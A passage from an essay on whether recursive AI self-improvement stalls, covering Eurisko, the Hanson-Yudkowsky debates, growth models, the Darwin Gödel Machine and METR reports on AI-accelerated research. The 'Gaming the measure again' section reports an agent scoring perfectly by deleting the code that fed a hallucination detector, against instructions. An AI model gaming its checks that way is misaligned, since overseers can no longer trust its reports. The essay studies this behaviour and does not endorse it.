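Participants also disagreed about whether keeping the code secret would help. Some thought secrecy would only put responsible researchers at a disadvantage to reckless ones. One participant suggested making such a program safer by limiting it to mathematics, letting it output only proofs, and resetting it to its original state after every run. Another objected that people would soon adapt the design to less restricted purposes.

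A more basic objection was that theory doesn't always come first. Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory, and inventors built working airplanes before anyone could design them from theory alone. A participant argued that studying Eurisko could at least provide an example, besides animal brains, of how an intelligent system works. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because he never denied that trial and error might produce a powerful AI. He objected that its builders wouldn't know what it would do after it had rewritten itself.

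## Whether Eurisko's stall shows a limit on self-improvement

What a program will do after rewriting itself matters much less if the rewriting soon stops producing improvements, as seems to have happened with Eurisko. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the Extropians list for three weeks in September 1998. A hard takeoff is unlikely if Eurisko stalled because of something that affects every self-improving system, but the stall is weak evidence about anything built later if Eurisko's own faults caused it.

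### The exchange of September 1998

Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five wins: the speech-understanding program Hearsay II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Eurisko. He expected a seed AI to develop in the same way, with sudden breakthroughs separated by bottlenecks.

Hanson questioned why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy improvements to itself, since human abilities have not grown that way. He argued that such improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. Growth is also social, he thought, because a whole economy improves together.

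In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) then used Eurisko to argue against Yudkowsky. He argued that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and a newcomer could almost catch up with the experts by studying it. Since nobody can do that, much of the skill must consist of small insights that take years to collect. Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson did not see how anyone could read Lenat on Cyc and get a different impression.

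Yudkowsky answered the same day, "Lenat's wrong." He said that Cyc had failed at all its major goals, and that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones. He answered the one-page argument by saying that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences but takes years to understand.

The relativity example is a fair answer, but it partly supports Hanson's view, because much of what a student learns in those years is small insights. The argument from Cyc is weaker. Yudkowsky suggested in the same message that Cyc stored common sense in the wrong form. If so, its failure doesn't show that a self-improving program can do without a great deal of knowledge. Today's language models fit Lenat's diagnosis better than his remedy, because they have an enormous amount of knowledge but learned it from text, without anyone typing it in as separate facts.

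### Easy improvements come first

Hanson next asked which other kinds of growth Yudkowsky would accept as comparable, such as the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, scientific progress, computer hardware and individual learning programs. Yudkowsky had already said that none of these was comparable, because a seed AI improves the thing that does the improving. He wrote this as y′ = P(y), meaning that the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. He didn't intend the equation as a forecast, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

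Hanson then described how diminishing returns could arise inside a self-improving AI. Suppose it keeps a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As it improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it will start with the easiest and most promising ideas, so later it has to test more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more effort. Hanson saw no reason to expect the AI's abilities to grow faster than the problems got harder, and said this hadn't happened in fields such as computer hardware.

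Yudkowsky was delighted with this argument and accepted much of it. He agreed that each level of intelligence would bring a spurt of ideas followed by a leveling off, "Just like AM and EURISKO". But he argued that a spurt might carry the AI to a higher level, where it could think of ideas that had been beyond it. He compared this to a ladder on which every rung lengthens the climber's arms. The climber either gets to the top or comes to a gap that is too wide and hangs there until a person gives it a boost.

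He also had an explanation for why human progress looks so much steadier. A society contains many kinds of minds, so a genius eventually turns up to get past each bottleneck. But each genius has only a limited number of insights, so no breakthrough leads to an endless series of others. An AI's progress would be more like that of a world in which all physicists had the same ability. They would all be stuck until they all reached Newton's level, and then stuck again until they all reached Einstein's.

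Lenat's programs fit the ladder fairly well. After AM leveled off, he built Eurisko. Eurisko's first heuristics were terrible, so he broke their code into small slots. Each of these boosts led to a new spurt of discoveries, but Lenat supplied both. He reports no case of either program reaching a new level by itself, which is the step Hanson doubted.

Hanson granted that a smarter AI could add new ideas to its list and rank the old ones better. But he said other growing systems do this too, and they have rarely grown faster than exponentially, that is, at a rising percentage rate. He asked for an argument that AI should be different.

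### A simple model

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a program's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to its ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is 10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), or 10 × *n* if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is below 1, the total can never exceed 10/(1 − *r*).

| *r* | Gain after 2 rounds | After 5 | After 20 | Limit |
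|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 21 | 61 | 573 | None |

Hanson's point about easy ideas is a reason to expect a low *r*, and Yudkowsky's point about a better improver is a reason to expect a high one. The ladder adds a threshold that a program must reach before a new spurt begins. If the next level is 50 points away, a program with an *r* of 0.5 never reaches it, but one with an *r* of 0.9 does so in the seventh round, even though its gains shrink each round.

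After two rounds, a process with an *r* of 0.9 is only two points behind one with an *r* of 1.1, although only the first will level off. Estimating *r* requires the sizes of at least two successive improvements, measured on the same scale. Eurisko's published record contains only one, which Lenat measured when rules that Eurisko had written let it search for variants of H13 about four times as fast, without finding any more useful ones. So nobody can calculate *r* even for Eurisko. The stall suggests that *r* was below 1 in mathematics, with the computers and the help Eurisko had.

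An exact value of *r* for Eurisko would not carry over to other systems, because *r* depends on how good a system's ideas are, how much time and computing it needs to test them, and how many improvements are left to find. A program whose edits were better informed than Eurisko's could have a much higher *r* on the same problem.

Diminishing returns also don't guarantee that a system will level off at a harmless point. If the first gain is 1,000 points and each later gain is 0.9 times the one before, the total gain approaches 10,000 points.

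Economists study a version in which growth is continuous. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a machine whose capability grows at a rate that depends on its current capability and a parameter for returns to scale. A common form is y′ = yᵖ, where *y* is capability and *p* is that parameter. If *p* is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If *p* is between 0 and 1, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero, but capability still rises without limit. The article attributes the outcome to the two forces Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about: ideas get harder to find, while the machine gets better at finding them.

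### The "bootstrap fallacy"

By 2007, skeptics were using the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that people most often mentioned AM and Eurisko in connection with this fallacy. He finds this ironic because those programs had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

Hall accepts that many programs have stalled, and asks whether every possible program must. One argument that they must is that no known intelligence improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees, for example, learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. Another argument is about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner starts with. Strong assumptions make learning fast but restrict what can be learned, while weak ones make it too slow for sizable problems. Eurisko faced this trade-off with its general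 and specific heuristics.

Evolution is the best counterexample to the view that Eurisko's stall shows a limit on self-improvement. Like AM, evolution searches for new structures and builds on the ones it finds, which makes the space of possibilities larger. Hall says that, by the reasoning that explains AM's failure, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so something must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex. He quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was puzzled by how genes can represent animals so that small genetic changes produce so many interesting ones. Lenat wanted the same property for his heuristics when he redesigned their slots. Evolution is good evidence that even a blind search need not stall early, though it had billions of years and huge populations.

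Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Science as a whole has no apparent upper limit, even though individual scientists get stuck in their ways. If people can build an AI as intelligent as a research scientist, they can build a community of them. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only with such a community, so a takeoff would be slower than some people feared. This is consistent with Hanson's point that growth is social, but the society could consist of machines.

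Another reason Hall wasn't alarmed was that he expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI learned to do well, and it is the skill that matters most for a program rewriting itself.

### Eurisko in the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is their word for a hard takeoff. Hanson's main example of using tools to improve tools was the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each generation of tools to build the next, but his team never became radically productive. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that most tools need, which usually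 come from a large community of builders and users.

*Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses Eurisko as an example, but first returns to the optimizing compiler and supposes that compiling its own source code makes it 20 percent faster. If the extra speed lets it find proportionally more optimizations, the next version is 24 percent faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8 percent faster, and the limit is 25 percent. The successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 points, each a fifth of the one before, so *r* is 0.2.

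Eurisko had far more freedom to change itself than a compiler does. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either humans or natural selection, because it could modify even the rules that modified its rules. Yet its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He blamed the quality of its changes, which were either blind or produced by simple rules. He said Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities.

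Hanson commented that Yudkowsky was ignoring Lenat's own theory of why the program slowed down, which Hanson found quite plausible. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his essays. The disagreement mattered for the larger debate because, as Hanson pointed out a few days later, a sudden takeoff through better architecture is less plausible if knowledge matters more than architecture. The two explanations overlap, since abstract knowledge that guides a search is still knowledge. The dispute is over whether a program needs a few deep principles or a vast number of facts.

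Another reader objected that all insights eventually stop yielding progress, as Eurisko's did, and that neither people nor computers have a magic ingredient. This exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's explanation. Unless someone can define insight independently of success, "Eurisko lacked insight" means little more than that Eurisko failed. The claim becomes testable once somebody builds a self-modifying program that understands code.

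Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the dispute more rigorous. He used *k* for the return on reinvested intelligence, which plays the same role as *r* above. A *k* below 1 gives a "fizzle", one slightly above 1 gives steady growth like that of the world economy, and one far above 1 gives an explosion.

Yudkowsky took the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then leveled off, until they pulled the rod out another twelve inches. That brought *k* to 1.0006, and the level kept doubling every two minutes. Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the pile does show that a process can level off many times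 and still run away after a small change. Fermi could predict when this would happen because he understood neutrons, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a similar prediction.

His argument for a fizzle generalizes AM's problem. In most searches, the possibilities multiply so fast that performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. Using base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3, and reinvesting that 3 raises the return to only about 3.001.

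In his case for an explosion, he answers Hanson's 1998 question about why AI should be different. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent investment, which is a reason to expect a higher *r* for AI than for an economy. But access to its own code helps an AI little if it can't improve that code. Eurisko could change its own workings, and it still stalled.

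### A program that edits its own code with a language model

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to testing Yudkowsky's explanation, because it uses a language model trained on a great deal of human code to write its edits. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses trials instead, as Lenat did.

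Their system starts with one simple coding agent. It consists of a language model and its scaffolding, which is the code that gives the model instructions, tools and a way of working. The model is frozen, so the system can change only the scaffolding. At first, the agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
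2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent has a chance unless its score is perfect. The chance is proportional to *s*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of working offspring the agent has and *s* rises steeply with its score. An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth, but this advantage nearly disappears once it has nine working offspring, if the other agent has none.

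Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs and feature requests from software projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In the best agent's lineage, scores fell below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56 before rising again. The changes were ordinary engineering. One agent, the ancestor of many later ones, could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

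Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions, which bear directly on the argument of 1998:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made all the changes, scores improved early and then tapered off, as Hanson would have predicted for an improver that never gets better. Scores went higher when improved agents made the changes. About 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench came from a search that was not recursive, and the other 11 or so came from using improved agents to make the changes. Improved agents also produced working successors more often. In the full system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit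 code, compared with 33 percent when the original agent made all the changes.

This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than anything in Lenat's papers, because it includes the comparison he never ran. But the SWE-bench results come from one run of each version, and the full run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a reduced one. Eighty rounds are also too few to show where the improvement ends, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would continue in a longer run.

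The gains did not always carry over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the scaffolding had developed around OpenAI's o3-mini. When the researchers swapped in two Claude models, it raised each model's score by only about one percentage point. They take this as a sign that the improvements generalize, but such a small gain suggests that some of the improvements made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. All these models are now long out of date.

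### Gaming the measure again

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal, which was to stop the model from writing out imaginary tool uses with invented results instead of using the tool, as it sometimes did with very long inputs. Their scoring code inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and treated those markers in the model's own text as a sign that it was making things up. The best possible score was 2.

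One agent legitimately scored 1.67. Another, number 114, scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, even though the instructions prohibited changing the markers. The imaginary tool use continued, but the detector could no longer find it.

This closely resembles what H59 did, except that H59 added false entries to the records that determined its Worth, while agent 114 removed true ones. The edit looks like routine tidying, since the new code has a comment about replacing text markers with a structured format, so it is hard to tell whether the model was trying to fool the detector. The archive would have rewarded the change either way. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when they didn't, but hiding them did not protect the markers that the functions relied on. Lenat had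 similar difficulty deciding how much of Eurisko to put out of reach.

To save computing power, Zhang and colleagues kept the system from changing the outer loop, which chooses parents and maintains the archive. Some related designs relax this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and says their gains extend across subjects. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are. This is closer to selecting for a high *r*, because an agent with a mediocre score can still be valuable for its descendants. Eurisko could edit its control code in 1982, but every such edit produced bugs.

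### A system that improves the training of models

Better scaffolding can't take an agent far beyond the model inside it. A system built by the company Recursive works on model training instead. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) describes how the system proposes a change to AI code, implements it, runs an experiment, and uses the result to choose what to try next. It checks for random variation and reward hacking before counting a result as progress.

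Socher reports results on three problems that many people had already worked on:

| Problem | Best before | Recursive's system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error of a small language model after five minutes' training (bits per byte) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Time to train a small model to a set standard | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| Average score for 235 pieces of low-level GPU code (1 = estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

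The first result took a day or two of automated research. The system went beyond adjusting settings and changed the model's design so that it could use information about pairs and triples of neighboring words or word fragments with little compute. This was a new combination of known techniques more than a new idea.

These numbers fit both sides of the old argument. Human contributors had already set 83 records for training speed, and the system cut training time by less than 3 percent, as one would expect if the easy ideas were gone. But that cut was at least as large as recent human improvements, so a better researcher can still make progress where ideas have become hard to find.

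Socher doesn't call this full recursive self-improvement, because the model that gets better is not the one doing the research. For that, the system would have to find its own shortcomings and rebuild itself, including its training. Recursive has reported some first gains but no value for the simple model's *r*.

### AI that speeds up human research

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, with people still in charge. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, distinguish this "co-improvement" from self-improvement, in which the AI works alone. They prefer co-improvement because they expect it to be faster and safer. They classify self-improving systems by which of five things they can change: the model's parameters, training data, objective, architecture and code. Only full recursive self-improvement covers all five,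 and at the end of 2025 they considered it theoretical. A human research team with AI assistants can already change all five, but then the people are part of the system that is improving. By Weston and Foerster's definition, Eurisko's work on Traveller was co-improvement, since Lenat reviewed its heuristics every morning.

The best measurements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines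 Update*, quote METR's guess that AI is responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the speed-up. They now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless someone deliberately slows things down.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

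A doubled pace is also different from a runaway process. If AI doubles the speed of research and the speed then stays there, ten years of progress take five. In a runaway process, progress keeps raising the speed by more than the growing difficulty of the problems lowers it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks this feedback into three links: how much research labor better models supply, how much that labor adds to research when computing power for experiments is limited, and how much the added research improves the next models.

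Multiplying the strengths of the three links gives a rough value for *r*. In an invented example, a 1 percent improvement in models supplies 2 percent more labor, 1 percent more labor produces 0.5 percent more research, and 1 percent more research improves models by 0.8 percent. Then *r* is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8, and the process levels off. If the same improvement in models supplied 3 percent more labor, *r* would be 1.2 and the process would accelerate.

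Davidson thinks METR's report shows that the link from better models to labor is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the other two links only a little, because a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later. So the report strongly persuaded him that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately that an explosion will follow. He is right to separate the two claims, because AM's first 200 concepts gave little warning of the next 300, and the lack of diminishing returns at Anthropic so far is similarly weak evidence about what will happen after several more rounds.

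### Which of Eurisko's limits remain

Several of the things that held Eurisko back no longer apply, though not to every system:

| Eurisko's limit | Darwin Gödel Machine | Recursive's system | AI in human-led research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blind edits, little knowledge of programming | Largely removed | Largely removed | Largely removed |
| Relied on a person to weed out bad results | Removed for its score on programming tasks; people still caught the gaming | Partly removed, by automatic checks | Remains |
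| Could not improve its own control code | Remains, because the outer loop is fixed | Remains, because it improves other models | Removed, but only with people's help |
| Could learn only what its tests measured | Remains | Remains | Partly removed, because people can choose new tests |
| Limited computing power | Remains | Remains | Remains, and may become the main limit |

The top row matters most for the dispute about the stall. Language models have largely removed the two weaknesses that Lenat and Yudkowsky blamed, and self-modification now works much better. This is strong evidence that a good part of Eurisko's trouble was specific to Eurisko, not inherent in self-improvement. It doesn't show that *r* is above 1 for any current system, because none of these results measures the size of several successive self-improvements.

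AI models' judgment has improved less than their programming. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

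Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training one to choose research directions is much harder, because success may take months to recognize. Likewise, simulated battles tested Eurisko's fleets, but people had to judge much of its mathematics.
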